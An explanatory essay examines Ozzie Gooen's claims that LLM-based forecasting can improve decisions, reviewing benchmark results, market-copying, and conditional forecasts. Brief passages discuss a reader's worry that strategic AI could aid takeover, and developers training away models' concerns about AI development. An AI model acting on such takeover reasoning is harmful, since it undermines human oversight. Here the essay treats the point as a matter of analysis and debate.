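# Ozzie Gooen's claim that language-model epistemic processes can improve collective and institutional decisions

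## What did Ozzie Gooen claim in 2024, and on what grounds?

In June 2024 Ozzie Gooen argued that systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could take over most of the work of research, estimation and forecasting. He thought that people and institutions that used these systems would make far fewer foreseeable mistakes. Gooen was then running the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit he had founded in 2019 that made software for estimating uncertain quantities. QURI has since stopped new work, as he announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026).

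On 26 June 2024 Gooen posted *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. ("LLM" is short for large language model, and a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger claim.) He called the post a rough brainstorm and said he preferred sharing preliminary notes to refining them for months. The post lists his claims in outline form, most with a line or two of support. Together they form a single argument, though he never presents them as one, and some parts have much better support than others.

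Gooen's basic unit is the epistemic process, which is any set of procedures for analysing an uncertain topic. A journalist working alone counts, as does a large system of people and programs. In an LLM-based epistemic process (LEP), language models do most or all of the work, though Gooen also applies the term when they do as little as about 10% of it. An analyst who uses a chatbot for the literature search may already meet that threshold, so claims about LEPs can cover anything from that analyst's work to a fully automated research department. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, searches, steps and memory for a particular use.

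Forecasters commonly grade themselves with the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions. Someone who says 80% about an event that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; if the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Gooen objects that the Brier score doesn't account for how hard the questions were, so scores from two different tournaments can hardly be compared. He would rather run a simple, fixed language-model epistemic process (LEP) on the same questions on the same day as a new system, and report how far the new system beats it.

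### A flood barrier, component by component

Gooen divides an LEP into more than a dozen components but does not follow one example through them. An invented example would be a city council that has to decide whether to spend £150 million on a barrier across its river mouth.

The system would begin by collecting data, such as tide-gauge records, insurance claims, engineers' reports and the city's accounts. Some data cost money, and Gooen thinks quick, cheap forecasts would show which are worth buying, because a developer can measure how much each source improves accuracy. The system would store what it learns in a world model, a set of assumptions about the place and its people, such as how fast the sea is rising, how many homes the docklands will hold and how often the council's projects overrun. He wants these models to be shareable, so that an insurer or a neighbouring town could use the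 same one. Part of the model might be plain prose, such as ten compressed pages forecasting the region's next ten years.

Some relevant information will not be written down. For example, only a retired engineer may know how the old pumps behave in a storm. Gooen imagines that the system would identify the engineer's opinion as useful, email a question, and offer a fee.

The next step is numeric modelling. Suppose the river now has a 2% chance of topping its wall each year, a flood costs £400 million, and the barrier would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected saving is 1.5% of £400 million, or £6 million a year. Over thirty years that comes to £180 million, which is more than the barrier costs. But if the council discounts future savings at 3% a year, they are worth about £118 million today, which is less than the barrier costs. For estimates like this, Gooen advises trying several very different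 approaches and combining the answers. The council would also want to see the discount rate, since it determines whether the savings exceed the cost.

The forecasting component turns all this into probabilities that someone can later score. A council needs at least the probability of a serious flood by 2040 if it builds the barrier and the probability if it does not. These are conditional forecasts, probabilities of one event given another. Gooen expects AI systems to go further and return what he calls scorable functions, which here would give a probability for every barrier height and every year. Most human forecasters would find that too complex. A program could write a rough version of the whole function and refine only the heights that councillors ask about.

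The last step is presentation, which covers the charts and wording that the council sees. Gooen would test whether readers understand the system's output correctly, because many people misread probabilities. He also imagines that a trusted system could sometimes act instead of reporting, for example by ordering someone vitamin D supplements rather than presenting the research on them.

Tide-gauge readings can't settle a question such as "will people generally regard the barrier as a failure in 2040?" Gooen proposes naming one fixed LEP now, running it twenty times in 2040, and averaging its answers. Forecasters could test that LEP on made-up futures beforehand to learn how it judges. He extended the idea in the comments on his February 2025 essay *6 Potential Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*. An AI would recommend a strategy today, the most trusted AI evaluator in ten years would grade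 it, and forecasting systems would predict that grade now. The prediction would give early feedback on decisions whose results take years to appear, provided the future evaluator deserves the trust.

### The argument in five premises

1. Language models can do every step of an epistemic process. Gooen supports this with an inventory: models can write forecasting questions and settle them, gather data, draft questions for experts, make forecasts, build dashboards and fit information to the reader. He adds that none of this means they do it cheaply or well. That leaves an empirical claim, but a modest one, and a sceptic can grant it without granting that the joined-up result is any good. He also expects the handover to be gradual, as with self-driving cars, and would rather ask what share of the work machines do than on what date they overtake people.

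2. Processes that run on language models are easier to test, copy and improve than human ones. A researcher can keep a fixed version of a model, run it five hundred times in parallel, change one thing and run it again, with no worries about its privacy or its feelings. Nobody can wipe a person's memory to see how they would have forecast last year's election. Gooen also points to money. Work on language models had added over $2 trillion to company valuations, while research on human reasoning had attracted nothing similar, and studies of human forecasters were expensive, few and narrow. The valuations show where the effort was going, which is some way from showing that forecasting in particular would improve.

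This too is an empirical premise, and it is mostly right for a bare model but less so for the systems Gooen has in mind. He expects ambitious LEPs to need a lot of scaffolding, though one of his cruxes is whether the gains will come from the scaffolding or from the models themselves. He concedes that heavily scaffolded systems change often, cost a lot to deploy and may not let users return to an earlier version. So researchers can easily study the model, but the council would be relying on the whole system. Gooen's remedy is small packaged LEPs that people can share and keep unchanged. Even an unchanged model becomes outdated, however. In Gooen's example, GPT-4 might make a decent guess in 2024 at the next year's American GDP but would do worse at the same task in 2030, even with web search. Models' judgments are also less stable than the premise suggests, and in December 2025 Gooen published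 a proposal for reducing their variance through repeated sampling.

3. Cheap forecasts can go inside ordinary software. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, remain a niche interest, and their design reflects the need to motivate human competitors. An AI forecaster needs no prize and no formal settling of each question once its training is over, and it answers on request. Gooen therefore expects forecasts inside tools for insurance claims, project budgets, product sales and accounts. He sees a safety advantage too, since a public market on whether someone will be assassinated could pay a killer, whereas a private query to a well-controlled system pays nobody. All this is a prediction about adoption, and he offers commercial reasoning for it but no measured case. It is most plausible for decisions that a firm makes thousands of times and can check within weeks. A flood barrier is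 not one of those.

4. People who forecast better make fewer foreseeable mistakes. Gooen illustrates this more than he supports it. Someone learns that a chatbot relationship will probably do them harm, and never starts it; voters learn that one of two candidates is predictably terrible. If a foreseeable mistake is a choice that a good forecast would have warned against, the premise is close to true by definition, so long as the person sees the forecast, believes it and acts on it. Gooen half says so, because his voters are the ones who trust the prediction. The rest he assumes, and a reader objected under the post that analysis is a long way from decision-making.

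He also argues, less obviously, that better forecasting would lead to more experimentation. Suppose a hundred projects cost £1 million each and ten of them will return £8 million each. Funding them all costs £100 million and returns £80 million, so a careful funder backs none. If forecasts can narrow the field to fifty projects that include all ten winners, the funder spends £50 million to get £80 million, and fifty unusual ideas get tried.

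5. Capable organisations coordinate better, and so fight less. The evidence Gooen cites is Steven Pinker's history of violence, *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which describes a long decline. He admits that the risk of large conflicts between large powers may have grown over the same period. The decline has many possible causes, and nothing in his use of it isolates skill at forecasting. He also sees that skill may not help two parties already in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. His hope is that capable actors would see such a trap coming and stay out of it. That is an assumption, though a reasonable one for some cases: two states can sign an arms treaty before the race begins if both can see where it leads.

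Gooen's outline leaves out two further premises. The first is that the forecasts are accurate, which he mostly treats as a matter of time and engineering. The second is that the people who make a decision use the forecast when making it. His opening claim begins with "if humans could forecast much better", and a city council with an excellent forecasting system does not meet that condition unless the councillors believe its forecasts.

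### Harms, and a tool that judges its own value

Gooen thought that if a project of this kind failed, it would most likely be by having no effect, but he also considered how one could do harm. AI companies might use better forecasting to build more powerful systems faster. He thought this was unlikely to be the net result, because the companies would have to become wiser about building AI but not about making it safe, even though safety is in their own interest, and because the groups able to restrain them would also be getting wiser. The weak point in this argument is the prisoner's dilemma, which he mentions himself. A company may forecast the danger accurately and still race if it also forecasts that its rivals will. He does call the matter a crux and says it needs continued attention.

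He returned to it in the comments on *6 Potential Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, after a reader worried that strategic ability might be the last thing an AI needed to take over the world. Gooen thought this was too simple. He guessed that a firm with a strategist 10% better might become 5% more effective per year, and that people would partly ignore high-level advice from machines, as they do with prediction markets and economists. This is a fair answer to the worry about takeover, but it assumes that strategic advice has limited effects, and whatever makes the advice too weak to speed up an AI company also makes it too weak to help a city council much. Gooen also recommended slow, expensive systems with little power to act by themselves.

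Gooen guessed that good epistemic systems would do some damage under repressive governments, such as those of China and North Korea, but that improvements elsewhere, for instance in Western governments, would more than outweigh it. He gave no estimate. He also worried about companies that can predict their customers better than the customers can predict themselves, and he wanted governments to step in, "hopefully with better epistemic infrastructure" of their own. Another risk he raised was that a more intelligent civilisation might grow so complex that it becomes unstable. He called this a predictable disaster, so he expected better prediction to help avoid it.

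Gooen's general reply is that a self-enforcing loop could cap the harm. He says developers of epistemic tools should use the tools to estimate whether further work does more good than harm, and that they could and should stop if they ever find it does more harm.

The loop depends on developers stopping when their tools indicate that further work is harmful. Gooen limits the claim to altruistic development, so it is fair to suppose that some would stop, but others might not. The research organisation Forethought argues in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that, as AI takes over more research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. Even ten well-meaning groups would have trouble all stopping. Suppose further work really is harmful, and each group has a tool that correctly identifies this 90% of the time. If the tools' errors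 are independent, the chance that all ten groups stop is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If all ten tools use the same underlying model and make the same errors, that chance rises to 90%, but in the other 10% of cases no group stops.

The loop also needs a tool that is reliable about its own effects. A flood forecaster can learn from thousands of past tides, but there are almost no past cases to show what forecasting tools will do to governments over twenty years, and a good record on tides would be little evidence of accuracy on that question. The developers who consult the tool also have money and careers that depend on the answer. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion*, an essay about relying on AI advice to halt runaway AI progress, accepts the general idea, but only if the systems giving the advice reason well. It also points out that AI developers have an incentive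 to train away any concerns their systems raise about AI development. A company could do this unintentionally by rewarding the answers its staff find reasonable.

Errors of this kind may not correct themselves. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* suggests that poor epistemics can be self-reinforcing, because people who reason badly also find it harder to see what would be an improvement. If a tool's assessment of itself were too favorable, it would recommend that work continue, and its makers would then build the next version. An outside evaluator and a stopping rule fixed in advance would make the loop more convincing. Gooen proposes neither in his 2024 post, and without them the loop is closer to an intention to be careful than a limit on harm.

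### The 2025 story about lock-in

In March 2025, Gooen published *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), which he labels speculative fiction. The loop fails in this story, although he did not present it that way. The story is set in 2028 and assumes that engineers have broadly succeeded in getting AI systems to do what people want. Each political camp has its own reasoning assistant. The most accurate one, DR-BAYSIAN, is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and only some academics and hedge funds use it. Management consultancies sell rivals that are punchier and more confident, have attractive graphics, and are good at limiting a company's liability for its decisions.

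At first the accurate assistant wins money by betting against the others. Its advantage shrinks as all the assistants come to agree on precise, near-term facts, and the less accurate ones develop worldviews that treat their lost bets as invalid or unimportant, or that are hard to test. The assistants compete for the remaining undecided users, and eventually most people with any resources defer permanently to one system, even on whether it is doing them good.

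The story differs from the 2024 post on whether people will adopt the more accurate tool. In 2024 Gooen wrote as though better forecasts, once cheap to produce, would spread through the world's software and people would act on them. In the story, evaluations show which assistant is best, but hardly anyone cares, and the managers buy something else. This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal. The 2024 post had already noted, as possibly dangerous, that a religious family might use forecasts to keep its children religious. In *6 Potential Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, published three weeks before the story, Gooen wrote that highly accurate intellectual work often spreads less well than the alternatives. The story also keeps the 2024 post's optimism about short-term decisions, many of which become close to optimal.

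Researchers have since looked for lock-in outside fiction. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation, and then absorb the reinforced beliefs as new training data. The researchers started from a loss of diversity they had observed in real ChatGPT use, and studied the mechanism with data mining, simulated agents and formal modelling. They fear that users' beliefs will converge, whereas users in Gooen's scenario split into hostile camps, so evidence for one outcome is weak evidence for the other. In both cases, though, a belief can survive because a machine keeps repeating it. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways AI could damage humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs.

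Gooen did not recommend less work on epistemic tools because of this. One of the story's closing questions is whether lock-in will arrive at about the same time as transformative AI. If it will, he thinks investing heavily in improving epistemics quickly could be worthwhile.

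## Can these systems now forecast as well as the best people?

Gooen's argument depends on accurate forecasts, which he mostly expected to come with time and engineering. That has largely happened for short-term questions with clear answers. By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate on such questions as the best human forecasters, although people still disagree about how fair the comparisons are and how much of the systems' accuracy comes from reading betting odds.

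### How an AI forecaster works

In July 2026 the top AI system on ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasting, came from the company Cassi AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, outlines how the system works in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). One past question on the benchmark was whether American health authorities would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before 1 January 2026. For a question like this, the system first writes sub-questions, which might include how many cases the authorities have counted so far and how fast the count is rising. It then writes search queries, retrieves pages, and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several language models make forecasts from what remains, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

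That last step can catch a mistake that most of the models share, which an average can't. Suppose three models out of five answer 40% because they have counted infected cattle as people. The median is then 40%, but a model that reads the reasoning might notice the mistake.

Many developers correct their systems' probabilities with Platt scaling, a formula fitted to past results that adjusts for a tendency to be too bold or too timid. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus of its own contests and about 80 outside sources, found that this improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (2026), Cassi leaves out this step because it finds that current models' probabilities are already reliable.

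Language models' big advantage is how much they can read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For one question, an agent from Preseen, a forecasting company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

### ForecastBench and its absent humans

Every two weeks the Institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from data series. An example is whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual during a particular 30-day period. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Entrants answer different questions at different times, so the Institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty, which deals with one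 of Gooen's complaints about the measure. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's own error.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the best human forecasters had a modest lead over the best model. Superforecasters, people who have forecast far better than most others in tournaments, scored 0.081, where lower is better, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. The median member of the public had fallen from second to 22nd in the rankings over the previous year.

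By July 2026 the Institute could no longer statistically separate several systems from the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, Cassi would fall at least this far behind by chance about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values from 0.14 to 0.16, which is weaker support for parity because a slightly worse system could easily produce them. Cassi was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The Institute thinks these questions are in some ways the better test because they often need judgment about one-off events, while looking things up helps more on dataset questions.

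The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024 and haven't competed since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) makes this its main objection. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is sound. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, for instance, answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered. The benchmark compares them indirectly, through a series of models that each shared questions with the next, and each step adds error. People have also had two years to start using AI themselves. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

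Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are much of what makes them good. This complaint is weaker than the one about dates, because the human score comes from a group's median forecast, which already cancels many individual errors. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October announcement made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single model with a crowd's median.

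In its July post, the Institute concedes that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that many of the margins of error overlap substantially, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Professionals who can answer back

Metaculus runs a contest, FutureEval, that compares bots with current human forecasts. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picked for their records, had three days for each of 99 questions and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus pooled the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, and did the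 same with the professionals' forecasts. This design addresses Good Judgment's complaints about old forecasts and solitary forecasters, but all the questions are short-term.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals, per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For an event that happens, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. If the professionals gave 60% to an event that happened, a score of −20.03 would put the bots at about 49%, and −0.26 would put them at 59.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so the contest provides almost no evidence that either team was better. The change since spring is also too small to mean much. Nearly all the improvement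 came between mid-2025 and early 2026, and in the year before that the bots had, if anything, fallen further behind.

The most accurate individual forecasters were still people. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer season, down from nine in the spring. Luck has a large effect on individual rankings with so many entrants and so few questions, so it may have been hard to know in advance which person would do best. Adding more bots to the team didn't help either, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals.

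### Have bots taken over the open platforms?

Gooen expected AI forecasters to "gradually dominate" open platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market site. He worried that people would leave and the sites would feel deserted.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament that anyone can enter, is a partial test. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots, running a general-purpose model with news search, came 37th among 551 entrants in summer 2025. In spring 2026 another came 33rd among 1,130. Specialised systems did much better, and de Neufville reports that one of them, Preseen, finished third that spring. On 20 August 2026, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first.

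This looks like gradual domination, though people still held the other five places in August. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). There is no sign of a ghost town so far, since the number of entrants roughly doubled between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Most of the newcomers were casual. Gooen's worry is about the regulars, and the number of forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions went from 51 to 54 over the same period. One tournament with $5,000 in prizes doesn't settle what will happen on sites where people trade for profit.

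### Reading the odds

Entrants on ForecastBench's main leaderboard see each market question with its market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. Prediction markets are accurate, so an entrant can score well by repeating the price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 more or less did this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

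Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much seeing the market price raises a model's score. The benchmark's index has a maximum of 100, and answering 50% to every question scores 50. On market questions, the Institute's own simply prompted models typically score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would score about 70.9. These models had no news search, so their scores are weak evidence about a system like Cassi's, but they show that a model can get a respectable score while doing almost no forecasting.

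Dominus, a pseudonymous writer, then compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests at once. The comparison is harsher than it sounds because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price in the entrants' instructions. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than copying that price would have.

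The two entries that came closest to beating the market were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. When tested on their own, both beat it, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This seems right, although the human result is based on only 57 questions. The superforecasters had the market prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". So the objection that the systems had market prices casts less doubt on whether they match the superforecasters than on how useful that would be in practice. Both started from a good estimate and improved on it slightly, whereas a council deciding whether to build a flood barrier will seldom have a market price to start from.

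Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a correct forecast of 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, and a forecaster who often says 100% will eventually be wrong and get the worst possible score on that question.

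A system that forecasts worse than the market can also improve on the market's forecast when the two are combined. Suppose two events both happen. The market forecasts were 90% and 50%, for a Brier score of 0.13, while an AI system's were 45% and 85%, for a worse score of about 0.16. Averaging the two forecasts gives 67.5% for each event and a score of about 0.11, which beats both, because the market and the system were each far off on a different event. The developers of AIA Forecaster, a system in which a supervising model reconciles several agents' forecasts, reported in November 2025 that their system did worse than the market price on questions from prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the price did better than the price alone, which would not have happened if the system had only copied the price.

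Some of the other evidence for AIA Forecaster is less reliable. The system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on ForecastBench questions whose answers were already known, but *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting such tests because a search may turn up pages written after the event. The developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. If a system read thirty results per question and the leaks fell at random, about 39% of questions would have at least one leak, though not every leak would give the answer away. A live test on 64 markets avoided this problem but was too small to show whether the system or the market forecast better.

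### Scaffolding or better models?

One of Gooen's cruxes was whether progress would come from the software around the models (scaffolding) or from the models themselves. Metaculus can roughly estimate how much scaffolding adds because it enters its own simple bots, which use a fixed prompt of about 30 lines and differ only in the model or search method. In autumn 2025 the five best scaffolded bots beat the comparable simple bot by 5 to 11 points a question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, while the best models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, good scaffolding is equivalent to between six and twelve months of model progress, and Metaculus estimates about nine. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasters.

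Scaffolding matters more than it used to. *FutureEval Spring Results* shows that the best simple bot fell from 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The underlying model still matters a great deal. Prompt-writing did not lift a weaker model to the level of the best, and in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested, the version set to reason for longer beat the standard one. A lead of six to nine months is useful to a company that sells forecasts, but for a nonprofit deciding what to build, it means that a general model will probably overtake this year's scaffolding next year unless someone keeps rebuilding it around newer models.

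Gooen was too pessimistic about who would build the scaffolding. He thought it was expensive and didn't expect people to create great scaffolding independently to win less than $50,000. The spring 2026 contest offered $50,000 to be shared among the winners. It attracted 111 outside bots, and hobbyists built seven of the top ten. In the previous season, some top-ten bots took less than 40 hours to build, and the better winners spent about $1.40 per question on model calls.

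### The rest of the work

Gooen also said that language models could automate almost every part of an epistemic process. Forecasting contests test only a small part of this, because the organisers give each bot a finished question with exact rules for settling it. In real research, someone also has to decide what is worth asking, notice which result matters, and explain it to a reader.

Bots make simple mistakes even in the part of the process that contests test. *AI forecasting in 2026* records that some bots mistook an open question for a settled one and submitted a near-certain forecast. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a bug over units. De Neufville adds that AI agents can't always read web pages that people can. These faults don't contradict Gooen, who never promised that the automation would be cheap or good, but they do compound across steps. If a process has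 ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole process succeeds only about 60% of the time.

Thinking of options is a separate skill from forecasting how they will turn out. A commenter on Gooen's post described an American ambassador who ended a two-decade deadlock over an agreement by meeting every member of the foreign parliament, which nobody had tried before. The commenter doubted that a language model could come up with such a plan, and suggested testing this by giving forecasters a list of options, some from models and some from people, and seeing whose do better. Gooen agreed that some kinds of human invention would be hard to beat for some time, but thought that machines could take over a lot of more generic strategic work, such as what some hedge-fund researchers do. Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval includes the test the commenter suggested.

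### Forecasting AI itself

Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance. Alexander gives an example from summer 2026, when top forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize.

If an event happens, a 5% forecast of it earns a Brier score more than three times as bad as a 50% forecast. One such miss proves little, since events with a true probability of 5% happen one time in twenty. But Alexander describes misses in the same direction every year, which are hard to explain as good luck for AI researchers. He adds that some experts don't accept that there is a problem.

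Part of the explanation may be that forecasters favor the status quo, a habit that serves them well elsewhere. Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That was sensible advice in the spring contest, where 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved to no, but it is poor advice for a field that has been changing quickly.

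Predictions about AI forecasting itself erred in the same direction, with one exception. The statistician Nate Silver had expected machines to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, whereas the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and got a parity date of November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The Institute announced likely parity four months before that central date. Extending a straight line worked well here, but it required a long run of comparable scores, which nobody has for many of the most important questions about AI. This lack of data matters for Gooen's hopes because Alexander thinks the people easiest to persuade to use automated forecasts are rationalists and effective altruists, and many of them most want to know how fast AI will improve.

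## Do better forecasts lead to better decisions?

A reader commented under Gooen's 2024 post that decisions begin at an earlier stage than forecasting contests, because somebody first has to turn the options into questions, such as how likely an agreement is if the government tries one plan or another. The answers then have to be accurate, and decision-makers have to use them. The reader could imagine language models managing this in insurance, where similar cases recur, but was sceptical about political problems that need ethical judgment or a new idea.

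Gooen replied about the questions and the accuracy of the answers, but not about uptake. He regarded conditional questions as a simple case of his scorable functions. He was optimistic that AI systems could answer them at least about as well as people, because developers could invent many artificial situations for training and testing. That is a low standard, since people may be bad at conditional questions themselves.

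The reader's story of the ambassador who won over a foreign parliament one member at a time illustrates the difficulty with options. In the story, an earlier forecast gives the agreement a 10% chance within a year. That forecast could be accurate and still be little help to the ambassador, who needed to know the chance of success under a plan nobody had thought of yet. Gooen answered that forecasting systems hardly try to come up with new ideas and can be useful anyway, and he is right when the options are already known.

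### What a correction is worth

Suppose a foundation is considering a programme that gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. If the probability of success is p, the expected value is 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6, so the programme is worth funding when p is above 37.5%. The staff think the chance is 50%, and a better forecaster corrects this to 45%. The foundation funds the programme either way, so the correction is worth nothing. For another programme with the same payoffs, the staff think the chance is 40% and the better forecaster says 30%, which reverses the decision. The staff expected to gain 0.4, but at 30% the programme loses 1.2 on average, so the correction saves the foundation 1.2.

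Accuracy scores don't track this value closely. If the corrected forecast matches the true probability, moving from 40% to 30% improves the expected Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01. Moving from 90% to 60% improves it by 0.09, nine times as much, but doesn't change the decision. So better forecasters do avoid more foreseeable mistakes, as Gooen assumed, but only when the correction moves the forecast across a decision threshold.

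Small corrections can't be worth much even there. A five-point correction saves at most 16 × 0.05 = 0.8, and it saves that much only when the old estimate was right at the threshold. The best AI systems improve only slightly on a market price, so a funder who already has a good estimate has little to gain from them. The case for using them is much better where people are making decisions with a poor estimate or none.

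### Conditional forecasts and causes

Correct answers to the council's two conditional questions, about the chance of a serious flood with and without the barrier, could mislead it badly.

Suppose a survey due next year has an even chance of finding that the sea is rising fast. If the sea is rising fast, the chance of a serious flood is 40% without a barrier and 20% with one. If it is rising slowly, the chances are 10% and 5%. The barrier halves the risk in both cases. But the council has an 80% chance of building it if the survey finds a fast rise, and only a 20% chance if it finds a slow one.

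A forecaster who assumes that the council builds should therefore assume that the sea is probably rising fast. The chance of a flood is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. If the council doesn't build, the sea is probably rising slowly, and the chance is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Both forecasts are correct, but a councillor who read them as the effect of the barrier would conclude that it slightly increases the risk of a flood. A causal forecast compares building with not building at the same rate of sea-level rise. Averaged over the two possible findings, the chance of a flood is 12.5% with the barrier and 25% without it.

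The rising sea is a confounder, meaning it affects both the choice and the outcome. In Alexander's political example, a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election and then continues after it. A correct conditional forecast therefore links their victory to a bad economy whether or not they do any harm. A prediction market can't settle a bet on the causal question because only one of the two futures happens.

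Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that adding the likely confounders to the question would partly fix the problem. The council would ask for the flood risk with and without a barrier, once assuming a fast-rising sea and once assuming a slow-rising one. In each case, the forecast risk would be half as high with the barrier. This method corrects only for confounders that someone thought to include. Ten yes-or-no confounders would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel, but an AI system could answer them all for a modest fee. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but he knows of no study of how well it works.

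The forecasting company FutureSearch sells the two kinds of forecast as separate functions. Its customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, recommends the conditional one for events outside the user's control. For a choice such as how much to fund a project, it recommends decision(), which forecasts the outcome under each alternative. The distinction is sensible, and building it into the software should prevent some mistakes, but it isn't evidence that the causal forecasts are accurate.

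### Tests in worlds that can run twice

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems didn't seem to fully understand the concept. By November 2026 the experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. The experts wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

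The Institute has also been testing models in simulated worlds, where researchers can go back and change one thing. In June, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) introduced a version built on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts what happens later. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, switch one civilisation's government to a republic or add 500 gold to its treasury, and continue the game. They call this part a demonstration. As a control, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with conditional wording when nothing in the game had changed. Its Brier score hardly moved, from 0.169 to 0.165, so the wording alone did not make that model's forecasts less accurate.

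In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger paper, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*. They played eight Freeciv games to turn 60, then replayed the rest of each game 1,000 times so they could compare a forecast with how often the event happened. After a model made its first forecast, they gave it one true fact about what happened later in the game and asked for a new forecast. When the fact should have shifted the probability by more than five percentage points, the 24 models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. They were much worse at judging how much to change them, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

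After the update, the models' average squared error was 0.119, equivalent to missing by about 35 percentage points. No model beat a baseline that ignored the new fact and used only how often such events happened in other games, which scored 0.064, or about 25 points. Most of the models' error was there before they learned the fact, so their main trouble was with forecasting Freeciv at all rather than with conditional reasoning. A forecaster who knew the true starting probability and ignored the fact would have scored 0.015, or about 12 points.

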